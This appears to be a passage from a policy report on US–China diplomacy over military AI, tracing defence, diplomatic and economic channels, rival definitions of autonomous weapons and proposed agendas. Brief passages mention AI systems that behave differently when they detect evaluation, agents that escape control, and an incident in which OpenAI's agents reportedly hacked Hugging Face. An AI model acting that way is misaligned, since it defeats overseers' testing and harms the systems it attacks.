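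When an officer is removed, the successor has to learn what earlier conversations covered, and any officer who has watched colleagues disappear has good reason to stick to written instructions when talking to Americans. This caution would hamper talks on AI more than talks on a familiar subject such as ship encounters, because officers have no settled position on AI to recite. That is a plausible inference about private behaviour, which public evidence cannot confirm. Turnover affected the American side too, as Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025.

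The regular staff talks held up better than the senior contacts. The crisis communications group and the maritime safety group both met in November 2026, ten months after the investigations of Zhang and Liu began. Offices with a fixed yearly task can carry on when their superiors lose their positions, though they keep to the subjects already on their agenda.

### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The first official US–China meeting devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, outside the defence channels. An account from Fudan University traces it to the presidents' meeting near San Francisco in November 2023. Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese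 delegation. It included officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the agency that plans China's economy.

American officials wanted to compare views on the risks of advanced AI, and they said beforehand that US technology controls were not open for negotiation. In the meeting they described their approach to safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

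Both governments later called the exchange constructive. The Chinese foreign ministry also described it as in-depth and professional, and listed the complaint about restrictions alongside the points of agreement. The ministry did not suggest that the wrong people had attended. Beijing could regard the meeting as a reasonable result because it put China's objections on record and gave China a say in how the world should govern AI.

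American assessments of the meeting became harsher over time. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call it a mismatch. They say the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. They also say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, a narrower subject than the safety and governance discussion both governments described publicly.

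The make-up of the delegations explains part of this drift, since a foreign ministry official who cannot discuss how to test a model will talk about what he knows. But Chinese leaders also wanted to object to American limits on advanced chips, which directly affected China's ability to build AI and which Washington had refused to negotiate. A team of Chinese engineers might have arrived with instructions to raise the same objection. China could fix a lack of expertise by sending other people, but to resolve a disagreement over the agenda, the two governments needed either a venue where they could discuss both trade and AI or an agreement to keep the subjects separate.

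No second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025.

### How AI moved to the economic channel

Talk of a new dialogue began before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Wire China noted American press reports, which neither government had confirmed, that the presidents would discuss one plainly military AI topic, autonomous weapons, and two others: unexpected behaviour by AI systems and misuse of open-source tools by private groups.

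CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technology issues in either government's summit readout, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* described the White House account as mainly economic. News of the AI dialogue came instead from Bessent. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. His description did not include autonomous weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the plan on 19 May, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

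For months nobody announced who would attend. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had released few details. MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. They worried that sending such a senior politician without specialists would repeat the Geneva problem.

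China chose He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads its trade negotiations. He met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Xinhua's report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and mentions in its last line that the officials also held dialogues on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said that Bessent and He Lifeng, as the two sides' lead officials, had held their "first dialogue" on AI within the economic and trade consultations. He said follow-up work would stay within those consultations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese-language report of the briefing, counts the New York meeting as their eighth round. "First" presumably means the first under this arrangement, since it leaves out Geneva.

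In a CNBC interview, Bessent said he wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups operating online, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He referred to an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and held the company's management responsible. Because these examples concern companies, criminals and civilian networks, a treasury secretary has a reasonable claim to that agenda, and a stronger one than an officer responsible for missile defence.

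The White House announced the result late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and had agreed on the AI incident channel. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's promise to hold the "next exchange" by November. The phrase implies that Washington counted the New York meeting as the first.

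CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reported the summit's promise of faster work on military crisis communications. Defence officials took up that work in early November, while finance officials kept the AI dialogue. Neither government explained how a warning would pass from one group to the other if an AI incident involved a weapon.

### Did the November exchange take place?

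Bessent told CNBC in September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and emergency communication. He repeated the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. A week later, EconoTimes still listed the talks as upcoming.

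Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, list of delegates or defence official. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

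The presidents therefore discussed AI by the deadline. Officials may also have held a working session, but this is unconfirmed. Bessent, who travelled to China for the summit, is the only official besides the presidents linked to the AI discussion in public accounts. Leaders bring large delegations, so a secretary of war or a Chinese general may have been in the room, but neither government said that either took part.

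A finance official is an odd choice to announce a principle for military operations. The presidents may have chosen the people they trusted to get a result, whatever their formal duties. The principle may also have been general enough to need no military expertise, with the hard questions arising only when someone has to turn it into orders. That would explain why no instructions had followed by the end of November.

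### Comparing the venues

Four kinds of venue have now handled part of the subject. They differ in what their participants can decide, what they know, how privately they can talk and what is likely to interrupt the talks.

| Venue | Authority | Expertise | Secrecy | Exposure to political shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: policy talks and commanders' calls | Commanders can act in their own regions; policy officials refer decisions upwards | Strong on operations; AI specialists do not lead | High, with brief readouts | High: China suspended talks over Taiwan in 2022 |
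| Diplomatic: Geneva, 2024 | Can settle wording but cannot instruct forces | Uneven, as it depends on who each side sends | Fairly high | Moderate: depends on the general state of relations |
| Economic: Bessent and He, 2026 | Close to both presidents; no control of forces | Strong on companies, chips and trade | Low: Bessent discusses the talks on television | High: tariffs and chip controls are on the same agenda |
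| Multilateral: summits on responsible military AI | None over forces; texts are voluntary | Broad, with officials, scholars and companies | Low, since the purpose is a public text | Low for the meetings, but major powers can refuse to sign |

The best choice depends on what the talks are for, and analysts disagree about that. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest technical exchange in which each side explains how it tests models for a few dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer concessions. These talks would need engineers and regulators, with enough senior officials to give the meetings weight. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom they quote, hopes for a way to manage crises, with agreed limits on matters including autonomous military escalation. That would require military commanders.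 Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, more modestly, America's own. Those would need negotiators with a mandate from both leaders.

Beijing's view of arms control is another obstacle to McGuire's aim. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which it distrusts partly because China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. If so, a defence venue could make Chinese officials more guarded from the start, while an economic one would let them discuss AI risks without appearing to accept an arms negotiation.

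The economic venue was also faster. Bessent and He already met often, and each could take a proposal straight to his president. After the 2023 summit, diplomats had taken six months to hold their one meeting in Geneva. In 2026 the finance officials went from a first conversation to an announced dialogue in under a week.

The drawback of this arrangement is that AI is now discussed alongside trade disputes. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to keep export controls out of the AI talks, and McGuire, who favours much tougher controls, agreed. The commerce ministry's September agenda listed AI with tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce. The governments did try to keep some of the bargaining separate. Their new Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", and the Council on Foreign Relations observed after the May summit that it seemed to leave AI and military technology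 "outside the room". But the same two men lead the wider talks, and if those broke down over tariffs, their next conversation about AI could easily be cancelled.

The Shenzhen meeting was a first test. On Monday 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later the presidents met anyway and reached their understanding on military AI. Bessent said competition over the technology would not affect the understanding. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) were less confident and thought the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would strain the relationship. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) also found the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The test was a mild one, since it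 was a single summit and both leaders were eager to appear friendly. The tariff truce was still open when they left, and they planned to take it up in Miami in mid-December.

In talks on military AI, unlike trade talks, an officer who explains why a targeting system failed also tells a rival how to make it fail again. Some Americans see gaining such knowledge as a benefit of dialogue. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, said dialogue shows Washington where China's AI is heading and helps it understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials can see that talking may expose their weaknesses. Sending diplomats instead of engineers to Geneva may have been a mistake, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe, but it also let China attend without revealing much.

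Multilateral talks avoid this problem because nobody expects secrets there. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. The organisers did not invite Russia. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action". China sent a delegation but did not sign. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

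These texts are not binding, so a refusal to sign is weak evidence of what a military will build. The refusals do show how little the two leading AI powers felt they needed the forum. Three months after A Coruña, Trump and Xi agreed to discuss AI directly. Smaller states lost influence as a result, because they take no part in talks between a treasury secretary and a vice premier, although they too could suffer from a clash that began with an AI error.

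Some Chinese experts would use both routes. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing work out detailed controls between themselves. They would also take their consensus on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations. The five nuclear powers already have a forum, the P5 process. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so negotiators would have to decide which uses to allow. They would need the help of officers who run those systems, but such officers have led neither the Geneva talks nor the 2026 dialogue.

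## What rivals can and cannot discuss about military AI

Even if the United States and China sent officers who understood military AI, there would be much they could not usefully discuss. They would use the same words in different senses, and secrecy laws would keep them from describing their own systems. Neither side could check what the other said about its software. The two governments also disagree about the purpose of such meetings. American officials want to discuss accidents, while Chinese officials also want to discuss the chips that Washington refuses to sell them.

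### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Chinese diplomats suggested a similar ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those with all of these characteristics:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
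- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Under the same proposal, an "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

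Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator (quoted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, 2024). The definition also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override.

A drone might circle over a coast, find a radar by itself and dive on it, while an operator watches and can call it off. An American officer would consider this drone an autonomous weapon. Under the Chinese test it is acceptable, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only radars. China's forces could therefore buy thousands of these drones while a Chinese officer truthfully said that his country wants to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons.

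The two texts differ partly because they have different purposes. The Pentagon uses its definition to decide which weapons need extra care, and senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before deployment. It doesn't ban them. China's list describes weapons that states should never have. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring all five characteristics makes the ban remarkably narrow and leaves out many weapons that China is developing. He has a strong case, since few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that killed at random. Chinese diplomats answer that a broader ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. The American definition is also unsettled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026)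 describes continuing disagreement over what the term means and calls for an update.

The Geneva talks are unlikely to produce a shared definition soon. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a November 2026 review conference. Delegates instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

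"Human control" causes similar trouble. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while Chinese officials speak of keeping weapons under human control. In the Brookings glossary, American experts define meaningful human control by three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon has been properly tested and its operators properly trained. An officer who approves a target every few seconds without looking at it would not meet these conditions, but a government could still say that a human was in control.

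Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writers have no established meaning for AI "loss of control" and generally treat it as any situation that falls short of control. Two militaries that disagree about what control means will therefore also disagree about which failures they should report.

### What officers may not say

In January 2025 a journalist asked a panel of American and Chinese experts how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared. At first nobody answered, according to Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, then explained that nobody there could speak for either military. She added that the United States had published policies on the use of AI in war, but participants were still waiting for similar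 public statements from China.

Those panellists were private scholars, who can speak more freely than serving officers but know far less. Legal reviews of new weapons, for example, stay largely hidden. China has a treaty obligation to check whether each new weapon complies with the laws of war, and a thorough check of an AI weapon would examine how it behaves in tests and how it fails. Mako finds that China reveals very little about these reviews and that other major powers are similarly guarded.

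Secrecy can also hide weakness. Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), argue that American forces have shown their advantage by using AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while China's military has not tested its AI ambitions in war. If they are right, a Chinese officer who discussed test results candidly might confirm that his side was behind. An equally candid American officer would risk telling a rival exactly how his systems performed in combat.

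### Claims that nobody can check

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Software with military uses may sit on civilian networks as well as military ones. An observer can also hardly tell a military drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not, because two drones from the same production line may differ only in their software.

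An inspector allowed to read military AI software would learn how to attack it, and its owner could install a different version the next day. Testing the software in front of a rival might not show how it would behave in use, either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), points out that some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

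A promise that neither side can check gives both a new reason for distrust when something goes wrong, as has already happened with agreements on cyberspace. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said at the January 2025 event that governments had spent a long time on rules for responsible behaviour online, but could not easily verify compliance and ended up accusing each other of violations. Stokes and Remler say that China complied poorly with its 2015 cybersecurity deal with the United States.

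Lu nevertheless thinks AI safety is easier to discuss than cyber norms, because it is more technical and neither country wants AI to escape control. This argument is reasonable for testing methods, which engineers can judge on their merits, but less convincing for promises about weapons already in service, which the other side must take on trust.

### Accidents and export controls

In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Officials and commentators in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied capabilities from American models, and Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recounts this dispute in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety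 Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) and asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

Xiao has seen this effect in private, unofficial talks too, and said in 2025 that each new set of sanctions made them harder. She also criticises her own government, which asks for substantive technical discussion but has not published an agenda, so Americans propose most of the subjects.

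Chinese delegates complained about American restrictions at the Geneva meeting in 2024, and they have reasons to keep doing so. Washington defends its chip controls partly by arguing that advanced chips would strengthen China's military. A Chinese official can therefore argue that chips and military AI are a single subject, and that a country trying to hold back China's AI has no standing to ask how it works. American officials fear that if they agree to negotiate over chips, they will have to make concessions for every conversation about safety. Some American advice also makes Chinese suspicion easier to understand. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025, an article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Washington to take the lead on military AI with its allies and gain an advantage it could use to pressure Beijing.

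### The agendas on offer

Writers in both countries have looked for subjects that avoid these obstacles. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Kahl proposed a longer list in his reply to Sisson. Sun offered a more cautious Chinese version in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), as did Qi in separate work.

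| Proposal | Who suggests it | Does it require secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of human control and a common list of failure types | Jiang; Kahl | No |
| Red lines for NC3, such as a rule that AI may not start an attack on the other side's nuclear command networks | Sisson; Jiang; Kahl | Not to make the promise, but a great deal to check it |
| A step-by-step study of where AI creates risk in nuclear operations | Sun; CNAS | Yes, unless both sides work from an invented command system |
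| Notice of exercises with drone swarms, with safety lessons afterwards | Kahl | Not for the notice; the lessons could expose faults |
| Notice of accidents | Qi; Jiang; Xiao | Not for the time and place; an opinion about the cause could expose intelligence sources |
| Rules for uncrewed systems, such as human approval before any weapon fires in a routine encounter | Kahl; CNAS | No |
| An exchange on test and evaluation practice | Kahl; Qi | Not for principles and procedures; yes for results |

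Qi's template for an accident message covers the time window, the affected sector, signs that someone faked the data, steps to contain the problem, and how sure the sender is about who caused it. He would use the channel only to establish whether an anomaly is real and spreading, and leave arguments about blame for later.

Sisson and Sun disagree about where to begin. Sisson notes that planners usually rank dangers by multiplying the probability of an event by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or start with the technology closest to deployment. Sun agrees that there is too little data on real failures to calculate probabilities. He would start with systems close to deployment and monitor the rest.

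A larger disagreement is over whether the militaries should hold detailed talks at all. Stokes and Remler want experts to work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, and to discuss conventional weapons too, including what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with another's. Sun would rather develop the principles leaders have already accepted than rush into substantive military dialogue, and he sees more room for cooperation on civilian subjects. Qi is closer to the Americans and would treat military AI as a core security issue, on a par with nuclear weapons.

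Sun's caution fits the low trust between the two governments, but general principles do not address the disagreement over human control. A Chinese delegation that wanted to go further could cite China's 2022 working paper, which supported exchanges on reducing risk through case studies, scenario workshops and the sharing of practice.

### A worked example: testing a targeting aid

Suppose the two militaries took up Kahl's idea of exchanging test "processes (not code)" and chose software that marks possible missile boats in drone images for an officer to confirm or reject.

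The meeting could begin with a problem that uses invented numbers. A stretch of sea contains 1,000 fishing boats and 10 missile boats. The software finds 9 of the missile boats but also wrongly marks 2 per cent of the fishing boats, so 20 of its 29 alerts, or about two-thirds, are false. Testers need to know how crowded the water will be and whether officers still look carefully after a long run of false alerts. Both sides could discuss all of this without revealing anything about a real system.

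They would then turn to their own practice.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Would reveal | How officials apply the published rules, what kinds of conditions they test in and how they train officers to reject bad alerts | Which office approves the software, whether anyone independent tests it and what an officer must do before firing |
| Would learn | Whether human control in Chinese units is a real check or a formality | Little about the written rules, which are public; more about which failures worry the Americans |
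| Where lawyers would stop it | At secret test results, at technical data under arms export rules and at anything the 1999 law on contacts with China's military forbids | At anything the state secrets law protects, which can include routine military procedures |

The 1999 law bars the US defence secretary from approving contacts with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including surveillance and reconnaissance operations. A drone that looks for missile boats nearly fits that description, so American lawyers would probably want to approve each slide beforehand. Chinese officers would initially reveal more, because the United States has already published much of what it would say.

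Both legal teams would not allow discussion of performance figures. If the Americans admitted that their software found nine boats in ten in clear weather but only five in ten in fog, Chinese captains would know to sail in fog. Without such figures, neither side could judge how well the other's software works. The exchange could still show that a rival knows how these systems commonly fail and has a procedure for finding those failures.

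Knowing that a rival handles AI competently could still affect decisions. Chris Meserole, who helped start an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, says that if each side believes the other doesn't understand how AI fails and is neglecting safeguards, it has an incentive to cut corners too. Evidence of a rival's competence could weaken that incentive.

### How unofficial talks feed official ones

Meserole's dialogue brings together Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. The Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, pays for it. By January 2025 the group had met 11 times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, by video.

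The organisers kept the talks private and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote down its understanding of subjects such as how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks this was among the most useful things they did. Dinners and side conversations helped members trust each other before the pandemic forced them online.

Schneider wrote scenarios to get participants away from their scripts. The first were short cases about disinformation, accidents with AI-enabled weapons and, early on, nuclear use. She made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, so participants could discuss a mistake without defending their own government. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a wartime error from escalating. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

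The teams created a glossary because they kept finding that they meant different things by the same terms. Each side wrote its own definitions. The American glossary appeared in August 2024, and the Chinese experts published theirs as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The Chinese-language edition from Tsinghua CISS quotes China's UN working paper on acceptable and unacceptable weapons, while the American glossary uses Directive 3000.09, so a reader can compare the two official positions. At the 12th round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 more terms about AI risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings notes that none of its definitions is official.

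Participants can carry ideas to their governments. Kahl had run the Pentagon's policy office before he led the American team. On the Chinese side, Xiao described a pool of nearly 30 experts who contribute even when they do not attend. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds Seminar on AI and International Security* mentions a professor from the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology who advised on scenarios. Such people can tell officials which ideas the other side might accept, though little of this becomes public.

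Participants claim one specific success. Kahl said the talks had revealed a shared aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that he was proud Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle in November 2024. Forrest went further and credited the endorsement to the glossary, which had come out eleven weeks before it. The timing fits, but both men had an interest in the dialogue's success, and neither named an official who had used its work. Stokes and Remler attribute the Biden-Xi statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". The dialogue may have helped the diplomats by showing that Chinese experts would accept the principle, but confirming this would require a negotiator's account or internal records.

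The influence of the September 2026 proposals is no easier to trace. Jiang called for a military hotline for AI incidents about two weeks before the presidents agreed on their AI incident channel. But the governments had been planning AI talks since May, American officials made their own proposal for incident warnings, and neither government has publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang paper.

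## What US–China defence meetings have recorded about AI

The United States and China held three rounds of their annual Defense Policy Coordination Talks between January 2024 and December 2025, and the Pentagon did not mention AI in its readout of any of them. Published accounts of the defence ministers' meetings do not mention it either. Scholars such as Sisson and Jiang can draft rules for military AI, but serving officials would have to put those rules on the agenda of an official meeting, most obviously the annual talks.

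### How a round of the policy talks runs

The talks last two days and usually alternate between Washington and Beijing. The January 2024 round was the first since September 2021 and the first in person since January 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Officials Host Chinese Counterparts for High-Level Talks* (2024).

Officials can prepare a round of talks through the defence attachés at their embassies. Alvaro Smith, the deputy assistant secretary of war for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side in December 2025. In *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, he mentioned the work of the attaché offices and his own frequent meetings with a Chinese officer, Major General Liu. The two sides probably settle agendas through these contacts, though neither government publishes them. The Pentagon also briefs reporters beforehand.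 Before the September 2024 round, a senior official called the talks a chance to discuss American concerns candidly, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Delegation to Hold Talks With Chinese Counterparts in Beijing* (2024).

A deputy assistant secretary leads the American delegation. The head of the Chinese delegation is a major general and a deputy director of the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation. The Washington Times (2024) described this level as relatively low and took it as a sign that contacts had not fully recovered from the freeze that began in August 2022.

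In Breaking Defense's *'Important step': US, China resume military-to-military policy talks after comms freeze* (2024), a US official said the delegations first settle the details of exchanges already planned and then discuss policy disagreements. Neither side has said how the delegations divide their time or whether specialists meet separately.

The delegations also plan further meetings. The January 2024 round was meant partly to set the agenda for the rest of that year, and in September Michael Chase, then leading the American side, urged the Chinese to complete the outstanding meetings before the year ended. Neither government publishes the plan. Putting AI on it would be more useful than mentioning AI in the policy discussion, because officers would have a date to prepare for and a reason to bring specialists.

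Each side then issues its own readout. The Pentagon's 2024 readouts listed American positions, while the Chinese defence ministry wrote mainly about the principles of the relationship. After the January round, the ministry said China wanted military ties based on equality and respect, and wanted to carry out what the presidents had agreed on military matters (Jiang, 2024, *China, US hold defense policy coordination talks*, China Daily).

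### The record from 2024 to 2026

Defence ministers have met less predictably. Lloyd Austin first spoke to Dong Jun by video in April 2024. They discussed defence relations and regional security, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Call* (2024). Olay's *Austin Meets Virtually With Chinese Defense Minister for First Time* (2024) adds that Austin stressed freedom of navigation in the South China Sea. Six weeks later they met in Singapore and disagreed about Taiwan and the South China Sea. Michigan Public (2024) reported that a Chinese spokesman, Wu Qian, still called the meeting "positive, pragmatic and constructive".

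In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in the talks for a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met Dong for an hour in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). In May 2026 Hegseth travelled to Beijing with Trump. Wang and Wei reported that no American defence chief had accompanied a president on a state visit there in decades. Dong and Hegseth exchanged views during the trip, but Dong then missed the annual security conference in Singapore for the second year running. Hegseth told the audience that he wished Dong had come (Citizen Digital, *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia*).

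The table compares the main contacts. It omits a video call between Hegseth and Dong in September 2025. A dash means the comparison relies only on the other side's account.

| Date and place | Level | Subjects in the US account | Subjects in the Chinese account | Does either mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January 2024, Washington: 17th policy talks | Chase; Major General Song Yanchao | Open lines of communication, operational safety, South China Sea, Taiwan, Ukraine, North Korea | Equality and respect; the presidents' agreements on military matters; fewer US operations in the South China Sea | US: no. China: not in press accounts |
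| 16 April 2024, by video | Ministers: Austin; Dong | Defence relations, open lines of communication, freedom of navigation | — | US: no |
| 31 May 2024, Singapore | Ministers: Austin; Dong | Taiwan and the South China Sea, according to press reports | Stable military relations; more exchanges | Not in press accounts |
| 14–15 September 2024, Beijing: 18th policy talks | Chase; Major General Ye Jiang | South China Sea, Taiwan, Chinese support for Russia's arms industry, North Korea, Middle East | Military relations, the next exchanges, issues of common concern | US: no. China: not in press accounts |
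| 31 October 2025, Kuala Lumpur | Ministers: Hegseth; Dong | More meetings on military channels | Policy dialogue to build trust; equality and respect | Not in press accounts |
| 15–16 December 2025, Washington: 19th policy talks | Smith; Ye | More kinds of military communication, strategic stability, crisis de-escalation, US interests in the region | — | US: no |
| Mid-May 2026, Beijing | Ministers: Hegseth; Dong | — | Military ties, issues of mutual concern | China: no |
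| 2–3 November 2026, Washington: 4th crisis communications group | Cynthia Carras; Senior Colonel Wang Wei | Practical communication measures, additional channels, faster communication | The presidents' agreements; avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation | Neither |

AI does not appear in any row. The evidence for its absence is strongest for the three rounds of policy talks, for which the Pentagon issued full readouts, and weaker where press accounts carry only part of a statement. Chinese phrases such as "issues of common concern", which VOV World quoted from the ministry's account of the September 2024 round, could cover almost any topic, including AI.

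The Pentagon also changed what it puts in its readouts. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Readout of 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) and *Readout of September 2024 U.S.-PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2024) list disputes that officials raised, including Chinese harassment of Philippine vessels. The U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) is shorter and lists no disputes. It omits Taiwan, although the two militaries almost certainly discussed it during two days of talks. The absence of AI from the readouts is therefore weaker evidence that it was not discussed in December 2025 than in either 2024 round.

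Neither government had announced a 20th round by early December 2026.

### The working group of November 2026

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group had the best opportunity to discuss AI, meeting less than six weeks after the summit where Trump and Xi approved the AI incident channel. Sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) said officials had been discussing better military communication before the summit.

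This group works at a lower level than the policy talks. Wang, for example, is deputy director of one bureau within the Chinese office. The two sides agreed that practical communication measures were important for reducing risk, and the U.S. Department of War promised further discussions on "key defense issues" in the coming months. The department did not explain what the "additional channels" on the agenda would connect. They could link more regional commands, cover a new subject such as space, or include the militaries in the AI incident channel.

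The Chinese spokesperson Chen Xi listed the presidents' agreements among the group's subjects. Those agreements have included the AI incident channel since September, so Chen's words could cover AI without naming it. But this is a stock phrase, and the Chinese navy used nearly the same words to describe the purpose of the maritime safety talks in Shanghai two weeks later, as Xinhua reported. When asked about reports that Hegseth and the head of the Indo-Pacific Command might soon visit China, Chen did not confirm them and said only that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogue at different levels, according to Global Times (2026).

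The lack of a reference to AI matters less here than in the policy talks, because a group that works out how to reach the other side quickly can do much of its job without knowing what the messages will be about. An officer could use the same link to report a stray drone or a lost pilot.

### Why AI is missing from the accounts

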